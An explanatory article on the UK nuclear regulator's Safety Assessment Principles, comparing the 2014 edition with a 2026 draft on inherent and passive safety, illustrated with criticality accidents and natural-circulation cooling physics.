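# UK nuclear safety principles that prefer inherent and passive safety to active measures

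## How the UK regulator judges nuclear safety

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the nuclear safety regulator of Great Britain, publishes guidance called the Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge whether a reactor, a fuel plant or a waste store is safe enough. In the engineering part, ONR prefers designs in which a particular harm cannot happen (inherent safety) to designs that keep the harm under control. Where a design does have to control a harm, ONR prefers features that work without power, moving parts or operators (passive safety) to machinery that has to start up, and it prefers machinery to people following a procedure.

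ONR currently uses its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which it lightly corrected in January 2020. On 27 July 2026, it published a proposed replacement for consultation, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026). The draft has roughly 120 pages, compared with 225 in the current edition.

### The site licence and the duty behind it

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to install or operate the kinds of nuclear installation defined in law. ONR grants each licence to a company, the licensee, for a particular site. The licensee cannot delegate its responsibility for safety. Licensed sites include power stations, enrichment and reprocessing plants, waste stores, and the yards that build and refuel nuclear submarines, though ONR does not regulate the design of the submarine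 reactors.

ONR may also attach conditions to a licence in the interests of safety. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a barristers' commentary, ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence. The important one here is Licence Condition 23, which requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case. The safety case must demonstrate that operations are safe and identify the limits within which the plant must stay. A licensee whose safety case is inadequate is in breach of its licence even if the plant is in good order.

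The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 also requires nuclear operators, like every other employer in the country, to protect employees and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated nuclear sites before ONR, explained in *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Plants* (1992) that this means an employer must keep reducing risk until the money, time or trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Regulators usually call this requirement ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable".

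The duty sets a goal and lets the company decide how to meet it. No British statute specifies how many cooling pumps a reactor must have, for example, so the inspector has no list of required equipment to check. The company has to argue that its plant is safe enough, and the inspector has to decide whether the argument is sound.

### The safety case

ONR's *Glossary of terms* (2026), which accompanies the draft, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies safety during each stage of an installation's life. In practice it is a large set of documents, typically with the main claims in a header document and the arguments and evidence in lower tiers.

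A designer might claim that a reactor's fuel will stay cool enough to remain intact if the main pumps stop. The argument might be that hot water rises and cooler water sinks, creating a flow that carries heat to a tank of water above the core fast enough. The evidence might consist of measurements from a test rig, calculations checked against those measurements, and records showing that the plant's pipes match the drawings. An inspector can question any link between the evidence, the argument and the claim. Accurate test results may still fail to support the argument, for instance because the rig was much smaller than the reactor.

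The safety case belongs to the dutyholder, the person or company with the legal duty for safety, usually the licensee. In the draft, ONR adds that the people in the organisation directly responsible for safety should own it. ONR assesses the case, but its main readers are the operators and maintenance staff, who need to know what limits they must respect, and the directors, who need it to make decisions about a hazard for which they are accountable. Colin Tait, a deputy director at ONR, said in ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that new guidance aims to restore safety cases to "their original purpose" as a practical tool, which suggests that many no longer served that purpose.

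In the 2014 edition, ONR says companies should not use a safety case to justify a design or business decision they have already made. If a case includes the claim that a facility is highly unlikely to fail, the process that produced the claim should be correspondingly reliable, with independent reviewers and protection against tight deadlines, commercial pressure and badly chosen incentive schemes. ONR describes such pressures as common cause failures of the process, borrowing the engineering term for a single event that disables several components at once. The draft keeps independent review and the expectation that effort should match the risk, but its principle on producing safety cases omits the rest of this material. The draft also adds that the owner of a safety case should make clear to the reader where artificial intelligence has substantially influenced the content or analysis.

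A safety case is largely a statement of intent for an early design, but it should contain developed evidence by the time the reactor is operating. Licensees also carry out a periodic safety review, usually every ten years, to check whether the case still holds as the plant ages.

ONR's inspectors check only a sample of the safety case. According to ONR, how much they examine depends on their confidence in the company's management and its process for producing safety cases, the hazards involved, and recent events at that facility or similar ones. A favourable judgement therefore rests partly on ONR's view of the company. Inspectors also visit sites to check whether the plant matches its description.

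### Faults, functions and the five levels of defence

A few terms recur in every safety case, and ONR uses them more narrowly than ordinary speech does.

A *fault* is any unplanned departure of a structure, system or component from the way it is meant to operate, whether caused by a defect, an outside influence or a human mistake. A *safety function* is a specific thing that must be achieved for safety. For a reactor, the basic safety functions are controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the fuel, and confining the radioactive material. A *safety measure* is anything that delivers or contributes to a safety function. In the ONR glossary, the term covers design features, equipment and human actions, so a concrete wall and a line in an operator's instructions both count. This broad definition lets ONR rank such different measures against each other.

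The *design basis* is the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account. In the 2014 edition, ONR adds that the planned operation of the plant's safety systems must enable it to withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. The 2026 glossary has a shorter definition and covers the plant's ability to withstand them under "design basis fault" instead.

For example, a crack in a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor is a fault that threatens the safety function of removing heat. A tank and pump that inject replacement water are safety measures. The event is within the design basis if the designers sized this equipment for a crack that large, and beyond it if the crack is larger than any they planned for.

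ONR does not want safety to depend on any single measure of this kind. *Defence in depth* means having several independent barriers, so that if one fails, the next can still stop the fault from progressing. Both editions divide it into five levels, which ONR takes from the requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. ONR describes the levels in general terms, so the table adds examples typical of a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor.

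| Level | Objective | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures by design | A reactor vessel with a wide margin between its working pressure and the pressure it can bear |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation before it escalates | A control system that lowers the power when the coolant temperature drifts, with an alarm for the operators |
| 3 | Control faults within the design basis so that they do not become accidents | Rapid insertion of the control rods, and emergency injection of water after a pipe break |
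| 4 | Control severe conditions that may exceed the design basis, and limit their consequences | Devices in the containment building that remove hydrogen before it can explode, once fuel has overheated |
| 5 | Mitigate the radiological consequences of a significant release | Sheltering, evacuation and iodine tablets for people living nearby |

The most important word in the definition is "independent". Backups that share a weakness give much less protection than the same number of independent ones. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators meant to supply power when the grid failed. Full independence is hard to achieve in a real plant, and ONR asks for it only "as far as practicable" (2014) or "where possible" (2026).

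ONR also wants safety to depend mainly on the early levels. In the 2014 edition, it tells inspectors not to accept Level 4 mitigation as a substitute for prevention or protection. In the draft, it asks for reliable early barriers, where practicable, so that later ones face fewer demands.

These levels describe the stage of an accident at which a measure acts. They are separate from ONR's order of preference, which ranks measures by how they work, from passive down to administrative. For example, a Level 4 measure can be passive, and a Level 2 measure can be a person watching a dial.

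### Guidance that inspectors apply by judgement

Few of the principles are law. ONR uses "must" in a short opening set, the fundamental principles, because they reflect legal and international obligations. One is that prime responsibility for safety must rest with whoever runs the activity that creates the risk. Nearly all the others, including the preference for inherent and passive safety, use "should", and a company has to meet them only so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE said in 1992 that it could have included that phrase in almost every principle, but this would have risked tedious repetition. ONR has left it out ever since for much the same reason.

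Inspectors apply only the principles relevant to the case. A principle about reactor cores does not apply to a fuel store, and a small modification does not require the whole set. Inspectors also demand more where the hazard is greater, which ONR calls a graded approach. Where the hazard is high or the risk is poorly understood, they may focus on the hazard and give less weight to estimates of how likely an accident is. ONR asks them to put an overall balance of safety ahead of rigid compliance with each principle.

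A dutyholder may also depart from the principles if it can demonstrate equivalent safety. ONR's draft keeps this requirement but slightly softens the guidance on it. In 2014 ONR warned that such a demonstration might need deeper examination, and told inspectors to advise dutyholders to discuss the method beforehand. The draft omits the warning and says inspectors "could" advise that early discussion avoids wasted effort.

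If a design uses a powered pump where a tank draining by gravity would have served, the inspector has to ask whether the tank was reasonably practicable and whether the plant as a whole is safe enough without it. The inspector cannot declare the design unlawful just for departing from the principle, which is not a statute. The principles are therefore weaker than rules, though perhaps less so than this suggests, because the company needs ONR's permission to proceed, has a legal duty to reduce risk, and must show why it did not take the better option.

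### From the 1979 principles to the 2026 draft

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then part of HSE, first published principles for reactors in 1979 and for nuclear chemical plants in 1983. It amended them in 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended removing avoidable inconsistencies between them and the electricity industry's design criteria. The 1992 edition merged the reactor and chemical plant principles. In it, HSE compared the principles to a yardstick, with the engineering principles as "the solid basis of the stick itself" and the numerical risk standards as the marks.

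The 1992 edition already opened its engineering chapter with a group of "key principles". *The new safety assessment principles*, a review by the consultancy Risktec, described the next edition, published shortly before it in 2006, as on the surface "almost unrecognisable" beside its predecessor. ONR kept the 2006 identifiers when it revised the principles in 2014, so current codes such as EKP.1, the key engineering principle on inherent safety, date from 2006.

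The Fukushima accident prompted the 2014 revision of the principles. The Chief Nuclear Inspector had found no significant gaps in the 2006 version but still recommended a review (ONR, 2014). In January 2020, ONR corrected typographical errors and updated references to legislation.

ONR's five key engineering principles in 2014 were inherent safety, fault tolerance, defence in depth, the identification of safety functions, and the identification of safety measures to deliver them. The order of preference for safety measures was only guidance under the fifth. In the 2026 draft, ONR moves the key principles out of the engineering chapter to much nearer the front and increases their number to eight. The order of preference becomes a separate principle, KP.7. Inherent safety moves from first place to fifth, behind the graded approach, the integration of safety with other requirements, the practical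 elimination of large or early radioactive releases, and defence in depth. ONR also no longer describes an inherently safe design as the "underpinning" safety aim for any nuclear facility. It is hard to tell whether this amounts to a demotion, because ONR gives no reason in its consultation document and most of the explanatory text under the principle is unchanged.

ONR is more open about how it treats very low risks. The 2014 edition set "basic safety objectives", numerical levels of dose and risk that ONR now proposes to rename "regulatory focus levels". Several would rise, including the level for a member of the public living near a site, which would go from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. ONR (2026) writes that inspectors should not seek additional safety improvements once a plant meets these levels. HSE took a similar approach in 1992, but wrote that assessors "need not" seek them.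 The company's own legal duty still applies after the plant meets the levels.

The independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, made 47 recommendations to the government in November 2025. In *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR presents its new draft principles partly as a response to the taskforce's call for a review of guidance and of how much risk is tolerable, and links them to "innovation and growth". ONR also used AI, with human oversight, to help draft the principles.

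When ONR (2025) announced the review, it planned to publish in the summer of 2026. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR then aimed to publish the final version in December, according to its *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026). There was still no sign of it in the first days of December. The July draft is therefore the latest wording available, and it is visibly unfinished, since the cross-reference for passive safety in the text on inherent safety leads to the principle on fault tolerance. The final edition may also change before long, because ONR intends to update the risk levels once a government expert panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk has reported, and it is open to a further revision after 2026.

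## What counts as inherent safety

In the 2014 edition, ONR sets an inherently safe design as the aim for every nuclear facility, as far as the facility's purpose allows. Such a design "avoids radiological hazards rather than controlling them", using an arrangement that makes a specific harm impossible. ONR's example is the criticality-safe vessel, a tank whose shape stops the uranium or plutonium inside from sustaining a nuclear chain reaction. An ordinary tank with an alarm and an automatic injection of neutron absorber would only control the hazard.

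### How the wording changes in the draft

In the 2026 draft, ONR changes the definition in three places. An inherently safe design now "eliminates" hazards instead of avoiding them, and prevents "a harm" instead of "a specific harm". ONR also puts an "or" between the two halves of the definition, so a design qualifies if it either eliminates a hazard or makes a harm impossible.

"Eliminates" probably changes little, though it sounds stricter than "avoids". In both glossaries, ONR defines a hazard as the potential for harm arising from an intrinsic property or disposition of something. Uranium-235 can split and release energy whatever tank it is in, so on a strict reading only removing the uranium would eliminate the hazard. A narrow tank still qualifies under the second half of the definition, because it makes one harm impossible. Dropping "specific" may matter more, because the word made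 it clear to inspectors that a claim of inherent safety covers one harm and not the whole plant.

The glossary entry has changed too. In 2014, ONR called inherent safety a higher standard than passive safety because it requires a demonstration that the harm is physically impossible. In the draft's glossary, ONR still defines inherent safety by physical impossibility but does not mention a demonstration. A tank that nobody has proved safe could therefore meet the draft definition, but not the 2014 one.

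The draft definition of inherent safety no longer includes the burden of proof, but in practice a company will still have to prove its claim. ONR expects verifiable evidence for the claims in any safety case, and elsewhere in the draft it distinguishes accidents that a company has demonstrated to be physically impossible from those that are only extremely unlikely.

### Less material, safer forms, less energy

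Both editions list three ways to approach an inherently safe design. These approaches resemble ideas that chemical engineers developed in the 1970s. In *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, Ellis credits those ideas to the safety specialist Trevor Kletz, whose motto was "What you don't have, can't leak".

Holding no more harmful material than the plant needs is one form of inherent safety. A laboratory that only ever handles a small fraction of the minimum critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, cannot have a criticality accident (an unplanned chain reaction). According to ONR's *Criticality Safety* (2024), a guide for inspectors, such a laboratory may not need a formal criticality analysis. But it must show explicitly why it needs no criticality safety measures, and there must be no foreseeable way for much more material to build up.

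A plant can also keep the material in a safer physical state, and the draft adds a safer chemical state. Reprocessing plants produce highly radioactive liquid waste, which can leak from a tank. Once operators have melted the waste into glass, it cannot leak, though it is still hot and radioactive. Uranium metal can burn in air, but uranium dioxide, the usual reactor fuel, is chemically safer because it is already an oxide and much less reactive.

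The remaining way is to reduce the energy available to drive an accident. A pressurised water reactor holds its water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so some of the water flashes to steam if a pipe breaks. A reactor cooled by liquid sodium runs close to atmospheric pressure and avoids this. However, sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, so it adds a source of chemical energy.

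None of these steps is enough to make a plant inherently safe in ONR's sense, and ONR says only that they can "assist". HSE's looser definition for industry in general, which Ellis quotes, describes an "inherently safer" approach as one that tries to avoid or eliminate hazards, or to reduce their magnitude, severity or likelihood. Halving the amount of radioactive liquid in a tank is inherently safer by this definition, but the tank can still leak. Reducing a hazard makes the harm impossible only if there is a physical threshold below which it cannot happen, such as the minimum critical mass for a chain reaction. Most leaks have no such threshold, which may be why ONR took its example from criticality.

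### A vessel too narrow for a chain reaction

Plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel often handle uranium or plutonium dissolved in acid. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits and releases two or three more neutrons. Each of these may split another nucleus, be absorbed without causing a split, or escape from the liquid. The chain reaction sustains itself only if, on average, at least one neutron from each split causes another split.

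Engineers express this with a multiplication factor, k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before:

k = k∞ × P

Here k∞ is the value k would have in an infinite volume of the solution, from which no neutron could escape. P is the fraction of neutrons that stay in the real tank. The reaction dies out if k is below 1. If k∞ were 1.6, for example, the tank would be safe as long as more than 37.5 per cent of the neutrons escaped.

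The composition of the solution determines k∞, while P depends mostly on the tank's shape. The liquid produces neutrons throughout its volume and loses them through its surface, so a tank with more surface for each litre loses a larger share. For a cylinder of diameter D filled to height h, the surface divided by the volume is

4/D + 2/h

Adding liquid increases h and shrinks the second term towards zero, but does not affect the first. If D is small enough, the first term alone ensures enough leakage to keep the solution below criticality, however tall the column is. The same reasoning applies to a slab-shaped tank, with thickness in place of diameter.

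In 1958, the Y-12 Plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stored a solution of uranium enriched to 93 per cent in vessels of this kind, 127 millimetres in diameter. According to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), vessels with these dimensions and spacing could not go critical with the solutions intended for them.

On 16 June 1958, workers were testing the vessels for leaks by filling them with water. They did not know that uranium solution had seeped into one vessel through a valve. When they drained the vessels into an ordinary drum, the solution came out ahead of the water. The drum was 552 millimetres across, and the liquid in it went critical when it was about 235 millimetres deep. By the formula above, each litre had at least 315 square centimetres of surface in the narrow vessel but only about 158 in the drum. Eight people received significant doses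 of radiation.

### The conditions behind "cannot happen"

The narrow vessels at Oak Ridge worked as designed, but the chain reaction they were meant to prevent started in the drum. In its criticality guide, ONR expects a safety case to show that a vessel's dimensions keep it safe for any "reasonably foreseeable" mass and concentration of material and any foreseeable change in geometry. Past accidents show several ways these conditions can change.

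A designer who relies on a narrow vessel to prevent criticality also has to consider the shape of every other place the liquid could reach. The US Department of Energy's *Summary of Past Criticality Accidents* describes a case at Hanford, Washington, in 1962, when about 46 litres of solution containing 1.4 to 1.5 kilograms of plutonium went critical in a 69-litre glass tank during a clean-up. Someone had apparently drawn the solution from a sump through a temporary line. A wide, shallow tray under a vessel would spread a leak into a thin layer that loses many neutrons, but a deep pit could collect it in a dangerous shape. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also tells inspectors to consider ducts and drains.

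Two slab tanks at a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, Russia, were designed to be 100 millimetres thick. After a criticality accident there in 1997, investigators measured thicknesses of up to 132 millimetres. A hard crust containing uranium had built up over many years, mainly where the tanks had bulged. The plant had also switched to uranium enriched to 90 per cent, although the tanks were approved only for 36 per cent. Designers had calculated that the pair would need more than 100 kilograms of uranium-235 to go critical, but McLaughlin and colleagues report that they did so with about 17 kilograms. The tanks went critical six times in about 26 hours, though nobody received a significant radiation dose.

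A nearby reflector, such as water, concrete or a human body, can scatter escaping neutrons back into the liquid. In January 1958, three workers at the Mayak plant in Russia unbolted an experimental vessel and lifted it to pour out the remaining solution, which they thought was well below criticality. Their bodies reflected neutrons into the vessel, the liquid changed shape as they moved it, and a chain reaction began. All three died within six days. The vessel was 750 millimetres wide, too wide for its shape to be safe, but reflection also reduces the safety margin of a narrow vessel. ONR says that companies should generally assume a thick, close-fitting reflector and take account of people nearby.

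Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so adding water to a very concentrated uranium solution can bring it closer to criticality. Adding still more has the opposite effect, because it spreads the uranium out and absorbs neutrons. The most dangerous concentration is in between and varies with the tank's shape, so a designer cannot simply apply one tank's limit to another. ONR would prefer the vessel to be safe even at this concentration. Otherwise the company has to show that the solution cannot reach an unsafe concentration, for instance by drying out.

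An accident at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in December 1958 involved both an unexpected concentration of plutonium and a change in the liquid's shape. A tank one metre wide normally received solutions with less than 0.1 grams of plutonium per litre. That day it held a layer of solvent containing 3.1 kilograms of plutonium. The layer was 203 millimetres thick and would have gone critical at 210. When the stirrer started, it pushed liquid up the walls and thickened the middle of the layer, starting a chain reaction in about a second. The stirrer then mixed the plutonium through the whole tank, making it too dilute to go critical in a vessel of any size.

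Neutrons that leave one vessel can enter the next. McLaughlin and colleagues write that several vessels, each of a safe shape, "can always be made critical" if they exchange enough neutrons. Designers therefore also have to fix the distance between vessels or put neutron-absorbing material between them.

A complete claim for a narrow tank might state that no chain reaction can start in it, with uranium of up to a given enrichment and at any concentration, as long as the walls stay within a given distance of each other and the next tank stays at least a given distance away. This claim would cover only one harm. The tank could still leak, or expose a worker to radiation from the liquid inside.

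McLaughlin and colleagues warn that safe shapes make accidents less likely but do not eliminate them. Their warning concerns real plants, where over decades some tanks do not meet the conditions that safety depends on. ONR's "cannot happen" describes a tank that does meet them, so the two statements are consistent. In both editions of its other criticality guidance, ONR asks companies to show that an accident would require at least two unlikely, independent changes in those conditions, with both in effect at once. This requirement implies that an accident is possible if the conditions change.

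Even if inherent safety amounts to a low probability of an accident, it changes what the company has to get right. A limit on how much uranium workers may put into a wide tank depends on their getting every batch right. At Tokaimura in Japan in 1999, workers poured seven batches into a tank 450 millimetres wide instead of the narrow columns specified in the plant's licence, and two of them died. With a tank of safe shape, safety depends instead on a few physical facts, which an inspector can measure and most of which change slowly.

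The historical record supports the use of safe shapes, though it does not isolate their effect. Nearly all process vessels in Russia had unsafe shapes before the country's first accident in 1953, and by 1968 it had replaced more than 95 per cent of them. Around 1960, Russia and the United States each had about one accident a year. The rate has since fallen to about one a decade, which McLaughlin and colleagues also attribute to closer attention from managers and the appointment of criticality specialists.

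Believing that an accident is impossible can also be dangerous, because people then see no reason to look for signs of one. At Novosibirsk, the records listed nearly all the equipment as having a safe shape, so the building had no means of measuring how much uranium was in the solutions. When workers found a uranium deposit in another vessel in 1996, nobody searched the slab tanks, whose safety limits did not require checks for build-up. At Tokaimura, the licence stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event, and the plant had no alarm system designed to detect one. Both editions of the principles present a reduced need for safety systems as a benefit of inherent safety, but this is reasonable only while someone keeps checking the conditions that the safety depends on.

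ONR has classified these vessels inconsistently. In 2014, it used one as its example of inherent safety, but in the section on criticality it called controlling the shape the main means of "passive engineering control". In the draft, it uses both labels in one sentence, describing passive control through "inherently safe measures such as geometrical constraint".

### What the plant's purpose rules out

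Both editions call for inherent safety only so far as it is "consistent with the operational purposes" of the facility. This rules out many options for a power reactor. A reactor has to contain enough fuel to sustain a chain reaction, so its designers cannot use the solution that works for a storage tank. Stopping the chain reaction does not stop all the heat, because the radioactive products of earlier fission continue to decay, and no valve or control rod can stop that decay. Just after shutdown, a reactor still produces roughly 6 per cent of its full heat output, or about 180 megawatts for a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts.

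A reactor site can still make particular harms impossible. A pond for used fuel with no pipe connections near the bottom cannot drain through a broken pipe there, although it could leak through a crack. In 2014, ONR asked designers to keep such connections to a minimum. In the draft, ONR wants designs that, where practicable, physically stop workers from putting core components in the wrong place. So it makes more sense to ask which harms a reactor design rules out than whether the reactor as a whole is inherently safe.

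The clause about purpose is also open to argument, because its effect depends on how broadly a company describes its purpose. If the purpose is to generate electricity, an inspector can compare different types of reactor. If it is to operate the design the company has already chosen, most of the hazards come with that design. The chemical industry has had the same problem. Before the toxic gas release at a plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, companies around the world justified large intermediate stores of toxic material by pointing to their protective systems. After the disaster, Union Carbide, which operated the plant, decided to reduce or eliminate such storage at all its similar sites, according to Ellis, so at least some of it had evidently not been essential.

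For criticality, ONR deals with part of the problem by asking the company to compare the available ways of carrying out a process and choose the safest that is reasonably practicable. The company should also show that it uses the minimum amount of fissile material and moves it as few times as the process allows. This approach still takes the process requirements as given, so an inspector has to ask where they came from.

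### Fault tolerance as the fallback

Where inherent safety is not achievable, ONR asks for a fault-tolerant design, in the same words in both editions. A failure or mistake should move the plant towards a safer state or have no significant effect. If it makes the plant less safe, the change should be slow. The harm remains possible in a fault-tolerant design, unlike in an inherently safe one.

A reactor's own physics can move it towards a safer state. In a typical pressurised water reactor, a rise in power heats the fuel, and hotter uranium-238 captures more neutrons, leaving fewer to sustain the reaction. The water also expands and slows fewer neutrons down. Both effects reduce the power before any control system acts. In the Chernobyl reactor, by contrast, steam bubbles in the cooling water increased the power, which contributed to the 1986 accident.

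In the draft, ONR says that changes in temperature, steam bubbles or the shape of the core should not cause "uncontrollably large or rapid increases in reactivity" (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow). Not every such effect has to reduce the power, but designers have to set limits on any that increase it.

A self-limiting reaction can still do harm. In the Novosibirsk tanks, gas bubbles from the chain reaction made the liquid less dense and stopped the reaction. Uranium particles then settled again and restarted it. McLaughlin and colleagues write that the tanks eventually reached a nearly steady state that could have lasted indefinitely if nobody had intervened. At Tokaimura, the power fell by only about half over the first 17 hours. The reaction ended after about 20 hours, once workers had removed the neutron-reflecting water from a jacket around the tank.

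The other form of fault tolerance, slow change, often comes from a large mass of material that takes a long time to heat up. Suppose a fuel pond loses its cooling. The water warms at a rate equal to the fuel's heat output divided by the water's mass multiplied by its specific heat, the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. Ignoring heat lost to the surroundings, 1 megawatt of heat would take about 81 hours to bring 1,000 tonnes of water from 30 °C to boiling point, and about 8 hours for 100 tonnes. Operators would still have to repair the cooling or bring in water, but with the larger pond they would have more than three days to do it.

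## What counts as passive safety

In its 2014 glossary, ONR defines passive safety as "providing and maintaining a safety function without the need for an external input". Its examples of external input are actuation (a signal or action that starts something), mechanical movement, power supply and operator intervention. This definition does not allow for degrees of passivity.

In its 2026 draft, ONR now treats passivity as a scale. Safety measures can be passive, active or manual "to different degrees", and a measure becomes more passive as it depends less on people, external power and moving parts. In the principles themselves, ONR adds working fluids to this list, meaning liquids or gases that must flow for the measure to work. Its example of a fully passive measure is a static structure that shields people from radiation. Passive measures that something active has to start are less passive.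 *An Approach to Assessment of Reliability of Passive Safety Systems* (Galushin, Trundle and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar IAEA scale with four categories.

### Borderline cases

The two definitions lead to the same classification for a concrete wall but for little else. ONR does not classify the examples below, so their classifications here come from a literal reading of its definitions.

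| Measure | 2014 definition | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete shielding wall | Passive | Fully passive |
| Cooling loop in which water always circulates naturally | Passive | Slightly less passive, because it needs a working fluid |
| Spring-loaded relief valve that opens when pressure gets too high | Doubtful, because part of it moves | Partly passive: it has a moving part but needs no signal or external power |
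| Tank that drains by gravity once an automatic valve opens | Not passive, because the valve has to act first | Partly passive: it needs an active start, then only gravity |
| The same tank with a valve that an operator opens | Not passive | Less passive, because it also depends on a person |

The relief valve is the hardest of these to classify under the 2014 definition. ONR lists mechanical movement as an external input, but the pressure that moves the valve comes from the plant itself, so it is hardly external. Elsewhere in the 2014 edition, ONR describes passive measures as ones that do not rely on control systems, active safety systems or human intervention, and the relief valve easily meets that description.

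The draft avoids this yes-or-no question, but ONR does not explain how to weigh one aspect of passivity against another. An inspector comparing a relief valve with a gravity-fed tank would have to decide whether a moving part matters more than a start signal. ONR says only that measures with many passive aspects are generally more reliable than those with few.

Other bodies use looser definitions. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), to which ONR belongs, collected several in *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018). Under one from the IAEA, a passive system may use active components "in a very limited way" to start itself, so the gravity-fed tank qualifies. European electricity companies go further and accept stored energy, including batteries, as well as powered valves that only have to move once. WENRA focused on what each system needs in order to work rather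 than on which systems deserve the label. This seems the better approach, since calling a system passive gives little information about it.

Calling a feature passive can still affect a safety case. Companies calculate the "unmitigated consequences" of an accident by assuming that every safety measure is missing or fails. In the draft glossary, ONR lets them assume that "passive safety features such as walls or pipes" remain in place unless the accident affects them, but it does not say which other features qualify. The exception is reasonable for a wall, which would still stand if a pump stopped. However, a company that applied it to a natural circulation loop would be assuming that the loop works in a calculation meant to show what happens when safety measures fail.

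### The separate meaning for waste stores

ONR's 2014 glossary has a second definition for stored nuclear material and for decommissioning. It calls a safety function passive if the company has minimised the need for active systems, monitoring and prompt human intervention. This is a weaker requirement than eliminating the need, so a store with ventilation fans could meet it if the waste would stay safe for a long time after the fans stopped.

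The weaker requirement makes sense for a store that operates for decades. Somebody will have to inspect the packages and repair the roof, so what matters is how soon they must act when something goes wrong. In 2014, ONR said that waste should be stable and immobile, and that the store should not need prompt intervention to stay safe. It accepted that some existing waste could not fully meet this standard until companies had retrieved and further processed it.

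The draft glossary does not define passive safety separately for storage. ONR still wants nuclear material in a "passively safe condition" as soon as reasonably practicable and expects companies to justify any delay, but the draft omits most of the 2014 list of what good storage involves. The decommissioning principle retains much of the old meaning. Before a company leaves a closed facility in "care and maintenance", often for decades, it should remove bulk hazardous material, immobilise what it cannot remove and clean out the pipework, so that there is little need for active systems or prompt intervention.

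### Why a passive measure need not be inherently safe

Both glossaries state that a passive system is not necessarily inherently safe. A passive measure works without help, but the harm it guards against usually remains possible.

A shielding wall is as passive as a safety measure can be, but only removing the source would make the harm impossible. If a certain thickness of concrete halves the radiation from a source, ten times that thickness reduces it to about a thousandth, though no thickness reduces it to zero. The designer chooses the thickness for a source of a given strength, and somebody could later bring in a stronger source, drill a hole for a cable or walk round to the unshielded side.

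A tank of water above a reactor can supply it without a pump, but only once the pressure in the reactor has fallen almost to that of its surroundings. Ten metres of cold water produces about 98 kilopascals (kPa), roughly one atmosphere, while a pressurised water reactor runs at about 150 atmospheres. According to WENRA, some designs lower the pressure by deliberately opening the reactor's cooling circuit and leaving it open, which makes it harder to confine radioactive material. Opening the circuit by mistake could itself have major consequences. The tank also eventually runs dry, and the valve that releases the water has to work, which is difficult to check if an explosive charge opens it and a test would destroy it.

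In natural circulation, water heated by the fuel becomes less dense and rises to a heat exchanger, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks back to the fuel. The flow continues as long as the fuel is hotter than the heat exchanger. It does not rely on a tank that could run empty, and in some designs no valve has to open, so the system looks close to inherently safe. But the force driving the flow is small, and the fuel can still overheat if the flow is too slow.

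### The force behind natural circulation

The driving pressure is the difference in weight between the cold column of water and the hot one, for each square metre of pipe:

driving pressure = density difference × g × height

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and the height is the vertical distance between the places where the water gains and loses heat. Suppose the cold water is 50 kilograms per cubic metre denser than the hot water, and the height is 10 metres:

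50 × 9.81 × 10 = 4,905 pascals, or about 4.9 kPa

This is about a twentieth of atmospheric pressure, or the pressure at the bottom of half a metre of cold water. A pump can overcome far more resistance than this. WENRA contrasts gravity-driven with pump-driven flow to illustrate what it means by a low driving force.

The water speeds up until friction in the pipes uses up the driving pressure. Friction increases roughly with the square of the flow. The density difference, for its part, depends on how much each kilogram of water heats up as it passes the fuel, and slower water heats up more. Putting these together for a loop of liquid water gives

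flow ∝ (heat ÷ resistance)^(1/3)

The cube root makes the flow less sensitive to resistance than the small driving pressure suggests. If deposits doubled the resistance, the flow would fall by only about a fifth. The water's temperature rise across the fuel would increase by about a quarter, and the larger density difference would partly make up for the extra friction. This assumes that the heat exchanger can still remove all the heat and that water fills the whole loop.

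### Failure when nothing breaks

An active system usually fails because a component fails, such as a pump that does not start or a cable that burns through, but a passive system can stop doing its job with every component intact. Helminen and Immonen (2026) write in *Allocating Reliability Goals for SMR Passive Safety Systems* that natural driving forces are normally small and that the forces opposing them can be of similar size.

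Hydrogen or nitrogen, for example, can collect at a high point in a loop, and unlike steam, these gases do not condense when they cool. In the loop above, a pocket of gas filling a little over half a metre of the descending pipe would lighten the cold side enough to cancel the driving pressure. In a system that condenses steam, gas can also build up in the heat exchanger and block the flow. Designers can fit vents, but the vents must also work. WENRA notes that trapped gas also affects some active systems, because they too rely on natural circulation in part of the plant.

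A low driving pressure can also make an ordinary component less dependable. A check valve is a flap that lets water through only one way. Engineers normally regard it as very unlikely to stick shut, but WENRA warns that this judgement may not hold for natural circulation. A driving pressure of 4.9 kPa pushes on a flap 20 centimetres across with a force of about 154 newtons, the weight of 16 kilograms. A slightly corroded hinge might stay stuck under that force but open easily under the pressure from a pump.

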